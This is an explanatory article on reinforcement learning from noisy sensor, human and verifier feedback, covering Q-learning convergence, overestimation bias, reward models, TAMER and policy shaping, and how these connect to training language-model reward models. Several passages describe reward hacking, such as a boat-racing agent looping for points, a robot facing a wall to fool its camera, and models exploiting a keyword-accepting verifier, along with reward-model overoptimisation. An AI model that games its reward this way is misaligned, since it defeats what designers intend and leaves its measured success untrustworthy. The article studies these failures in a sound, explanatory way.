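# Learning from noisy human and sensor feedback in reinforcement learning, and its link to reward-model training

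## Rewards, raters and the kinds of error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards in future.

An agent's reward may come from a sensor, a person watching the agent, a model that imitates such a person, or a program that checks the result. All of these sources make errors. Researchers who work on learning from noisy feedback study when an agent can learn the intended behaviour despite those errors, and when it learns the errors instead.

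### The reinforcement learning loop

In the standard picture, set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent observes the state of its environment at each step and takes an action, and the environment responds. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone earns more reward, so the policy settles on roughly that rule.

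The agent's goal is to maximise its expected return. If the rewards in one run are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return of that run is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The expected return of a policy is the average of this sum over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. The agent can only estimate that average from the runs it has tried. Because the goal is an average, an error in the rewards that cancels out over many runs leaves the best policy where it was and costs only time. An error that does not cancel changes the goal itself.

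### True and observed reward

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats everything outside the agent as the environment, including the source of the reward. Under this description, the reward is whatever number the agent receives, so it cannot be wrong. To describe errors, we need to distinguish the true reward, the score the designer intends a behaviour to receive, from the observed reward, the score the learner gets. If the thermostat's thermometer reads three degrees too high, a policy that holds the reading at 70°F gets the full observed reward at every step, but the room is at 67°F and the true reward is 0.

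Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a formal theory on this distinction. One of their examples is an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The agent scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race. Another example is an imagined house robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it read the maximum. Most reinforcement learning methods tolerate some noise in the reward, but in these cases the observed reward is wrong even on average.

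The designer also chooses what counts as the true reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that if a language model reaches the correct answer to a mathematics problem through faulty steps, the observed reward for that answer is an error only if the designer meant to reward sound reasoning. Two designers could therefore disagree about how noisy the rewards were in the same training run.

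### Four sources of reward

Sensors are the oldest source of noisy feedback. Wang, Liu and Li (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* that temperature and lighting affect a robot's sensor readings. These errors are often unrelated to what the robot is doing, though the shower example shows that they can depend on it.

A live rater is a person who watches the agent as it learns and scores its actions or signals approval or disapproval. Wang and colleagues observe that different instructors may give drastically different feedback. Live rating also takes a lot of human time. Modern systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch in full.

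Rating everything an agent does would take too much human time, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) put a reward model between the rater and the agent. A reward model predicts, from a limited amount of human feedback, what reward a behaviour deserves. The raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair, and the reward model scored everything else. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to train it on Atari games and simulated robots. In the experiments with real raters, this took between half an hour and five hours of human time. However, the reward model can reproduce the raters' errors, and it adds its own where it fits their judgements badly or has too few of them.

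Finally, a verifier is an automatic check. Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by how they work: some compare a final answer with an answer key, some run the response (such as a program against a set of tests), and some are language models acting as judges. A verifier costs little to run and needs no rater, but it can be wrong. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and a test suite may pass a program with a bug that no test covers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), the verifier is a vision model that judges whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task. The paper treats that judge as a noisy channel for a yes-or-no reward, and places it in the same line of research as faulty measurements and unreliable human teachers. The grouping is reasonable because the agent receives only a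 number from each of the four sources and cannot see how it was produced.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Harmless errors differ from dangerous ones mostly in what they depend on. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random and systematic errors for verifiers, and the definitions also apply to the other sources of feedback. An error is random if, once the true reward is fixed, its probability does not depend on anything else about the behaviour. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else, such as the format of an answer or the presence of a certain word. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic error exploitable if it favours the agent and the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

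Suppose a cleaning robot can either mop, for a true reward of 1.0, or sweep, for a true reward of 0.6. The robot has no access to these values, so it tries each action several times, averages the reward readings and picks the action with the higher average.

Suppose first that each reading is the true reward plus random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The noise is two and a half times as large as the gap between the two actions' true rewards, so a single reading of each ranks them correctly only about 61% of the time. After n trials of each action, the difference between the two averages centres on 0.4 with a standard deviation of √(2/n). The chance that this difference is positive, which ranks mopping first, is Φ(0.4 / √(2/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance reaches 95% at about 34 trials of each action and 99.8% at 100, so this kind of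 noise only slows the robot's learning.

Now suppose the sensor halves every reading. Mopping averages 0.5 and sweeping 0.3, so mopping still ranks higher. This error does not fluctuate, but the definition counts it as random because it depends only on the true reward. It can still slow the robot's learning, because the gap between the two averages has halved to 0.2. If noise of the same size as before enters after the halving, 95% confidence takes about 136 trials of each action instead of 34, four times as many. Random errors in a yes-or-no reward shrink the gap between good and bad in the same way, by a factor J that depends on the two error rates.

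The third case is a camera that scores cleanliness from an image. When it points at a blank wall, the image shows no dirt and the average reading is 1.2, but the true reward is 0 because facing a wall cleans nothing.

| Action | True reward | Average reading, noisy sensor | Average reading, halving sensor | Average reading, faulty camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sweep | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
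| Face the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

With the same noise as before, the robot ranks the wall above mopping about 80% of the time after 34 trials of each, about 95% of the time after 136, and practically always after 1,000. As in the first case, averaging finds the action with the highest average reading, but here that action is the wrong one, so more data make the error more likely.

An error rate measured before training can also mislead, as the wall example shows. If one camera position in a thousand faces a blank wall, a robot that wanders at random gets a false reading 0.1% of the time, and an engineer who audits the camera then will find it almost perfect. Once the robot has learned to face the wall, every reading is false. Random errors keep a fixed rate throughout training, as Egashira and colleagues note, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the policy determines where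 the camera points. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as much as on the camera, since a robot that never turns towards a wall will never find the fault.

Systematic errors can also lower the agent's reward. If glare from a wet floor takes 0.5 off every reading after mopping, mopping averages 0.5, and the robot will sweep instead, no matter how much data it collects. But the robot can avoid this error by waiting for the floor to dry after mopping, which earns the full 1.0. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they trained language models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in one particular format, the models stopped using that format, and training was only delayed. When it accepted any answer that contained a chosen keyword, performance stalled below its normal level or, with a different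 keyword, collapsed.

### Training against a reward model

The usual way to turn human judgement into a reward for language models takes three steps. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They began with a language model they had already trained to produce passable summaries by imitating human ones.

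1. **Collect preference labels.** A rater reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. The record of that choice is a preference label. The team released a set of 64,832 such comparisons.
2. **Fit the reward model.** A copy of the language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, learns to give the preferred summary of each pair the higher score. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference.
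3. **Train the policy.** The language model now plays the part of the agent. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

Errors enter at the first step. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Not all of these disagreements are errors, since some pairs are nearly tied and there is no objective standard for "better". But a reward model trained on such labels still has to learn from data with frequent disagreement.

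The third step differs from the thermostat's loop in ways that Lambert lists. The action is a whole response, the response does not normally determine the next prompt, and there is usually no discounting. The policy also starts as a capable model and has something to lose. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a post x and a summary y, the reward in training was

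R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes that summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the summary loses 0.3 from its score. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers usually call the term a KL penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

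Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. A reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything its raters compared, and without the penalty the policy may find text of that kind that scores higher than it deserves. Further training can then raise the reward model's score while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards such text, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and it may only slow the policy down. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it had much the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early, although the result may have been sensitive to the training settings.

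*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used the same three steps to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and the steps became the standard recipe for chat models.

### From random errors to exploitable ones

Wang and colleagues point out that early work on noisy rewards mostly assumed unbiased noise. This was often a fair assumption for a sensor on a simple robot, since an agent with few actions has few ways to make the sensor err in its favour. It is less reasonable for human feedback, because a person's mistakes depend on what the person is looking at, and less reasonable still for reward models. A language model can produce almost any text, and training makes high-scoring text more likely, so it explores a reward model's errors far more thoroughly than a robot with few actions would. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method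 named in 2024, replaces the learned reward model with a programmatic check, which many researchers initially assumed was hard to game. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it errs. Random errors usually just slow training, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. If the verifier accepts a type of bad answer that the policy can learn to produce, progress can stall or collapse, even when such answers were rare at the start.

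## Sensor noise as a problem of averaging, 1989 to 2018

Sensors misreport rewards for several physical reasons, and averaging reduces some of the resulting errors much better than others. Flickering light pushes individual readings up and down, and these errors largely cancel. Drift in a sensor's calibration cancels less easily, because readings taken close together share the same error. If each reading has independent noise with variance σ² and all n readings share a calibration error with variance τ², their average has an error variance of τ² + σ²/n, which never falls below τ². Occlusion depends on what the robot does. For example, a gripper that closes on a cup may hide the cup from the camera just when the reward depends on seeing it. Delay can leave the reward value correct but attach it to the wrong action, since a reward that arrives three steps late goes to whatever the robot is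 doing by then.

In an early example, Pendrith and Ryan trained a six-legged robot to walk forward (*Estimator Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, 1997). The robot dragged a computer mouse behind it, and the mouse's movement determined the reward, which was positive for forward motion and negative for backward or sideways motion. The signal was very noisy, and its quality varied markedly with the walking surface.

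### Learned success detectors

A mouse on a cradle cannot detect whether a robot has opened a drawer. For tasks like this, many robotics researchers now show a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and ask whether the robot succeeded. They use the answer as a reward, or to filter which recordings to train on. A false positive in the filter is hard to notice later because, as *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out, the failed attempt enters the training set as a good example and nothing in the data marks it as a failure.

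In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy equals 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives J, the share of the true difference between success and failure that remains in the observed reward.

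| Detector | Type | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General-purpose | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Guardian | Robot failure detector | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| RoboReward-8B | Robot failure detector | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Robot failure detector | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Even the best detector loses nearly half of the difference. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded 0.60, so J was at most 0.20. If the errors were random and the noise stayed the same size, a gap one-fifth as large would take 25 times as many trials to detect.

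The detectors' errors were systematic, however. The detectors were almost perfect when an object's visible movement determined the outcome, but close to chance when the outcome depended on whether two things had touched. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success, which favours the agent. Longer reasoning did not remove this bias. Cropping the video to the region that determines the outcome helped more, but raised the strongest detector's score by only a little over two percentage points.

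Some of the mistakes are large. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that missed the handle and left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that opened the drawer.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends heavily on the test. RoboReward-8B came first on its developers' benchmark, with an average error of 0.665 points on a five-point scale, but it trailed most of the general-purpose models in the *FailBench* comparison. *TOPReward* (2026) reports a much higher figure for its own method, 0.965 on 279 recordings, but this is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A detector can rank attempts well and still give many wrong rewards if the cut-off between success and failure is in the wrong place.

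The choice of threshold also determines which kind of error is more common. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an off-the-shelf vision-language model too inaccurate for their robot, so they trained it further on the robot's labelled attempts. They then counted an attempt as a success only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer failures through but also discards more real successes.

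### Why Q-learning tolerates random rewards

The early theory dealt with milder errors than these. In 1989 Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry of the table:

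Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)]

Here maxᵦ Q(s′, b) is the highest entry for the new state s′ over all actions b. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the entry towards the new evidence.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the whole table converges to the correct values with probability 1, even if the rewards are random. The rewards must be bounded, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the step sizes for each entry must satisfy two conditions:

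Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞

The first condition lets the estimate move any distance from its starting value. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise in single rewards to stop mattering. A step of 1/n on the nth visit meets both, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. With this step size and no later rewards to consider, the update rule computes the average of all the rewards so far.

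The proof uses a card game built from the agent's history. Each card records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. To simulate an action, a player goes down the stack from the newest card until a card matches the current state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, using only the older cards from then on. On tails, the search continues. Watkins and Dayan showed that the Q-learning table always holds the exact optimal values for this game. As the stack grows, the game's average rewards and its chances of moving between states approach those of the real environment, because the recorded experiences are unbiased samples of it.

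Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, reached the same result using stochastic approximation theory, which studies how to find a quantity from noisy measurements. Their version requires the variance of the rewards to be bounded, but not the rewards themselves, so it also covers Gaussian noise.

In both theorems, r is the observed reward. Watkins and Dayan assume that its average depends only on the state and the action. The cleaning robot's faulty camera meets that assumption, since its readings average 1.2 whenever the robot faces the wall. Q-learning would therefore converge to the correct values for the camera's readings, and the robot would learn to face the wall.

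### What noise costs in samples

A proof of convergence does not establish how long convergence takes, and the 1/n step adapts slowly when conditions change. If a robot moves to a new surface after 1,000 readings and the average reading shifts, the 1/n step needs another 1,000 readings to move the estimate halfway to the new level and 9,000 to move it nine-tenths of the way. A constant step of 0.1 covers nine-tenths in 22 readings. But a constant step violates the second condition, so the estimate keeps fluctuating. For a step of size α, its variance levels off at α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single reading. With a step of 0.1, this equals the variance of an average of 19 readings.

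In Pendrith and Ryan's simulations, the 1/n step gave the smallest error while the signal's mean stayed fixed, and by far the largest when the mean jumped. Their algorithm, ccBeta, increases the step when successive errors have the same sign, which means the estimate is lagging behind the signal, and reduces it when they don't, since the errors are then probably noise.

On the walking robot, they compared ccBeta with a hand-tuned constant step in two versions of a learning algorithm related to Q-learning. Learning was steadier with ccBeta and about as fast. With the constant step, walking speed fluctuated much more in one version and fell sharply partway through training in the other. But ccBeta responds to any lasting change in the readings, whatever the cause. If the mouse slipped on a smooth floor and recorded too little movement, the estimates would follow the wrong readings as quickly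 as correct ones.

In *Noisy reinforcements in Reinforcement Learning* (2006), Moreno, Martín and colleagues tested how much noise Q-learning could tolerate with a fixed amount of training. Their agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for trying to leave the grid. They added zero-mean Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and trained for 2,500 episodes. They also varied the grid size and whether the grid had walls, which gave 18 settings in total.

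Plain Q-learning found a correct policy in every run in only 3 of the 18 settings, all on the smallest grid (5 × 5). Moreno and colleagues then replaced each reward with a moving average of the recent rewards for the same state, and the count rose to 16. Their conclusion that classical reinforcement learning doesn't work with noisy rewards is too strong, because the convergence theorems guarantee a correct policy only in the limit, and 2,500 episodes may have been too few.

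Larger grids need more data because the goal is further away. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no walls, the values of stepping towards the goal and stepping back, for an agent one step from the start, differ by about 0.10 in a 5 × 5 grid and about 0.035 in a 10 × 10 grid. Telling the two moves apart therefore takes roughly eight times as many readings in the larger grid, even before counting the extra noise along the longer path.

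The moving average was less reliable against occasional large pulses of noise. It succeeded in 30 of 48 settings, compared with 4 for plain Q-learning, but learning stagnated in 14 of the 16 settings with 10 × 10 grids. Moreno and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been unable to unlearn what it had learned from the noise in the first episodes.

### How a maximum turns noise into bias

Averaging gives an unbiased estimate of each action's value, but Q-learning also takes the maximum of those estimates, and the maximum is biased. Van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* (2010) that this bias can cause large errors in Q-learning.

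Suppose a state offers ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each is off by an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average. The highest of the ten is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰. The average of the highest estimate is therefore

∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and the integral runs over all values of x. The agent concludes that the state is worth about 1.54 when it is worth 0. With two actions the average would be 0.56, and with a hundred about 2.51. Economists know the same effect as the winner's curse: the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

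More data reduces the bias. If each estimate averages 100 readings with the same noise level, the bias for ten actions falls to about 0.15. But Q-learning uses the inflated maximum to update the previous state's value, so the error spreads from state to state and can build up.

Van Hasselt demonstrated this with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 kinds of one-dollar bet, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave the table for a payoff of zero, which is the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a step size of 1/n, Q-learning's estimated value for every bet was between $22.63 and $22.67.

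The error lasted so long because the step size was 1/n. Every bet leads back to the same table, and the discount factor was 0.95. Once all the bets have similar inflated values, the nth update replaces a fraction 1/n of the old value with 0.95 times nearly the same value, which removes only 0.05/n of the error. The error shrinks roughly as n^−0.05, so halving it takes about a million times as many updates. A step size of 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly, brought the values down to about $9.60 in the same number of rounds.

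Double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B, and trains them on separate experiences. At each step the agent picks one of the tables at random to update. If it picks A, it finds the action a* with the highest value in A for the new state, but uses B's value for that action:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

An action may have the highest estimate in A because A happened to overestimate it, but B's error for that action is independent of A's. In the ten-action example, B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0, which is the correct value.

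When the actions differ in value, Double Q-learning tends to underestimate instead. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same standard normal errors. Table A ranks the worse action first about 24% of the time, so B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76, which is 0.24 below the value of the best action. The ordinary maximum would average 1.20, a slightly smaller error of 0.20 in the other direction.

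Double Q-learning can still produce better behaviour, since underestimates do less harm if they leave the right action with the highest estimated value. Van Hasselt tested it against Q-learning on a small grid where every step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability. Double Q-learning received much more reward per step, although after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's.

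Overestimation is still common in algorithms that replace the table with a neural network, according to *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025). The same selection effect contributes to overoptimisation, where a policy favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

### A reward model for removing noise

Double Q-learning keeps noise from inflating the maximum, but each update still contains a single noisy reward. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced that reward with a prediction. They trained a neural network R̂ to predict the reward in each state s by minimising the average of

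(r − R̂(s))²

over the agent's experience. The prediction that minimises a squared error is the mean, so the network learns the average observed reward. The agent then uses R̂(s) in place of r when it updates its estimates of how good each state is.

In the simplest case, a table of average rewards replaces the network. The average of N independent rewards that the agent has seen for the same step has 1/N of the variance of a single reward. Using this average also makes the update as a whole less noisy, provided that high rewards don't tend to come with low estimates for the next state.

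Romoff and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, adding Gaussian noise with a mean of zero to the rewards. They compared it with the better of two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One was ordinary PPO, and the other also learned to predict rewards but did not train on the predictions. The average gain rose from 29% at a noise level of 0.1 to 176% at 0.4, the highest level. Each gain is a percentage of the better version's improvement over a random policy, so it becomes very large when noise has kept that version from learning much. At 0.4, HalfCheetah gained 494%, while the other three robots gained about 70% on average. With no added noise, the method did about 8% worse than the better version of PPO, presumably because the network introduced errors of its own and there was no added noise for it to reduce.

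The network's inputs also matter, because some of the simulated robots lose reward for using large motor forces. A network that receives only the state cannot distinguish a gentle action from a forceful one in the same state, so it averages the penalty over both.

R̂ is a reward model, like the one Christiano and colleagues had fitted to human comparisons a year earlier. Romoff and colleagues used R̂ to remove noise from a reward the agent already received at every step. R̂'s predictions can approach the true reward only if the noise in that reward averages zero for each behaviour.

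Some departures from this assumption do little harm. In another test, Romoff and colleagues replaced the reward 40% of the time with a random number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so the average observed reward was 60% of the true reward. The network therefore learned a scaled-down reward that still ranked behaviours correctly, and the method again beat both versions of PPO on all four robots.

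A constant error can be worse, because if a sensor adds 0.2 to the reward at every step, an agent that should reach a goal quickly earns an extra 0.2 for each step of delay. The method would not help with the faulty camera either. R̂ would learn a reward of 1.2 for facing the wall, and the agent would receive that wrong value with less noise than before. Wang and colleagues propose a separate correction for bias and note that it can be combined with this kind of variance reduction.

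## People giving rewards in real time, 2001 to 2018

Many people can judge behaviour they can't program or demonstrate. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), Zhang, Torabi and colleagues compare them to sports coaches, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. From about 2001, researchers let such people train agents directly, usually by praising or blaming the agent as it acted. This feedback differed from sensor readings in ways that averaging doesn't fix.

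### Feedback as a reward

Early systems used the person's signal as the reward, or as part of it. In 2001 Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a software agent in the online chat world LambdaMOO that learned from users' approval and disapproval. In 2006 Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a Q-learning agent in a virtual kitchen, and added each trainer's signal to the environment's reward.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that this approach often produces positive reward cycles, in which the agent repeats a loop that earns praise. Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal, and the episode ends when it gets there. The trainer gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back forever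 earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26, so an agent that maximises its return never reaches the goal. With a penalty of 0.5 for each step back, the loop still earns more than walking to the goal, at 2.89. With a penalty of 1, equal to the praise, the loop earns only 0.53, so the agent does better by walking to the goal.

Every step towards the goal in this example deserves praise, but adding the praise up is a mistake. Designers can add a reward without creating such loops if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a score. An agent that returns to where it started then loses what it gained on the way. But a person pressing a button is unlikely to follow this formula. The guarantee also requires Φ to stay the same throughout training, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists human feedback among the signals that shift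 as the agent learns.

### The habits of live trainers

Thomaz and Breazeal studied how people used the reward signal in the virtual kitchen. The trainers gave more praise than blame, the imbalance that lets an agent gain reward by repeating a loop of actions. The trainers also used rewards to guide the agent's next action, for example by rewarding an object it had not yet picked up. A standard learning algorithm credits that reward to whatever the agent has just done. Thomaz and Breazeal later also changed the agent so that it responded to blame by returning to its previous state where possible.

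The balance of praise and blame depends on the agent and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes Minecraft experiments in which most of the feedback on one task was negative, because the trainers began by discouraging wrong moves. The only trainers were two of the researchers, so this may not be typical.

Feedback also arrives late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds takes 6 to 24 more actions in that time. Brain signals can be faster. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), seeing an error produces a characteristic negative peak in a person's brain activity within 80 to 300 milliseconds. But a classifier has to detect that peak among other activity, and its mistakes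 add noise to the feedback.

Finally, trainers give less praise as the agent improves. If the agent treats silence as a reward of 0, it will unlearn the behaviour the trainer has stopped praising. With a step size of 0.1 and no later rewards, seven silent repetitions cut an action's estimated value by more than half. The trainer may be getting tired, or may be judging each action against what the agent already does.

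### TAMER: predicting the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. A person who sees a Tetris piece land badly can disapprove at once, even if the damage will only show many moves later. The agent therefore doesn't need to add up future feedback. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the trainer's signal and chooses the action with the highest prediction:

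a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

Here Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted signal for taking action a in state s. Choosing this way is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0, and it removes the loop in the earlier example. The predicted signal is 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away, so the agent always steps towards the goal.

In the experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum w · f, where f is a list of numbers describing the state and action. When a signal h arrives, TAMER adjusts the weights with a step size α:

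w ← w + α (h − w · f) f

TAMER reduces the squared error of its predictions, as Romoff and colleagues later did with their reward model, so random errors in individual signals tend to cancel out. It makes no update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may be distracted or already satisfied. The agent therefore keeps what it has learned when the trainer gives less praise.

To handle delay, TAMER spreads each signal over recent steps. It assumes that the trainer meant one particular step, and gives each step a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the one. If p(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, a step that began t₁ seconds ago and ended t₂ seconds ago receives

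credit = ∫ p(x) dx, from x = t₂ to x = t₁

Knox and Stone used this rule for Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The update then uses the average of the list f over these steps, weighted by credit.

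Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. One of the better algorithms that learned without a trainer cleared about 5 lines in its third game and took 120 games to reach 50. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent. Algorithms that searched over whole policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games.

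In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people at first learned faster than a standard algorithm tuned for 20 episodes of training, but the algorithm caught up after about five episodes. The trainer's skill limited how good the agents became, and those with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the algorithm.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell et al., 2018) extended the method by using a deep neural network for Ĥ. The agent learned to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images with about 15 minutes of feedback.

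### Policy shaping: allowing for wrong labels

TAMER averages out a trainer's mistakes without estimating how common they are. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) made the error rate part of the model. Its algorithm, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" from the trainer as a label on the action and assumes each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others.

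Suppose an action has received m approvals and n disapprovals. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ᵐCⁿ. Give both possibilities equal weight before any labels arrive, and let Δ = m − n. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the action is right:

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. Only the difference between approvals and disapprovals matters, so five approvals and three disapprovals give the same result as two approvals alone.

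In the terms used for sensors and verifiers, the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 1 − C, so J = 2C − 1. A right action gains J net approvals per label on average. At C = 0.8, J is 0.6, and a right action reaches Δ = 2, which gives a confidence of 0.94, after three or four labels on average. At C = 0.55, J is 0.1, and the same confidence requires a Δ of about 14, which takes roughly 140 labels. At C = 0.5, the labels contain no information, and the probability stays at 0.5.

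Advise then combines the trainer's labels with what the agent has learned from the environment's own reward, by multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Suppose an agent has two actions, and its own experience gives the first a 30% chance of being the best. If the first action has Δ = 2, the second has no labels, and the trainer considers exactly one of them right, the labels give the first a 94% chance. The products are 0.30 × 0.94 and 0.70 × 0.06, so the first action's combined probability is about 87%.

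Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured the gain over learning without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the reward gained 0.54 and 0.11. With C = 0.55 in Pac-Man, Advise did about as well as learning without feedback (−0.01), while adding feedback to the reward scored −0.47. But with C = 0.8 and labels on half the actions, Advise gained 0.13 in Pac-Man, less than the 0.25 gained by a method that used feedback to bias the choice of action.

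The agent also needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned almost as if it had no feedback. Assuming 1.0 made learning faster in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

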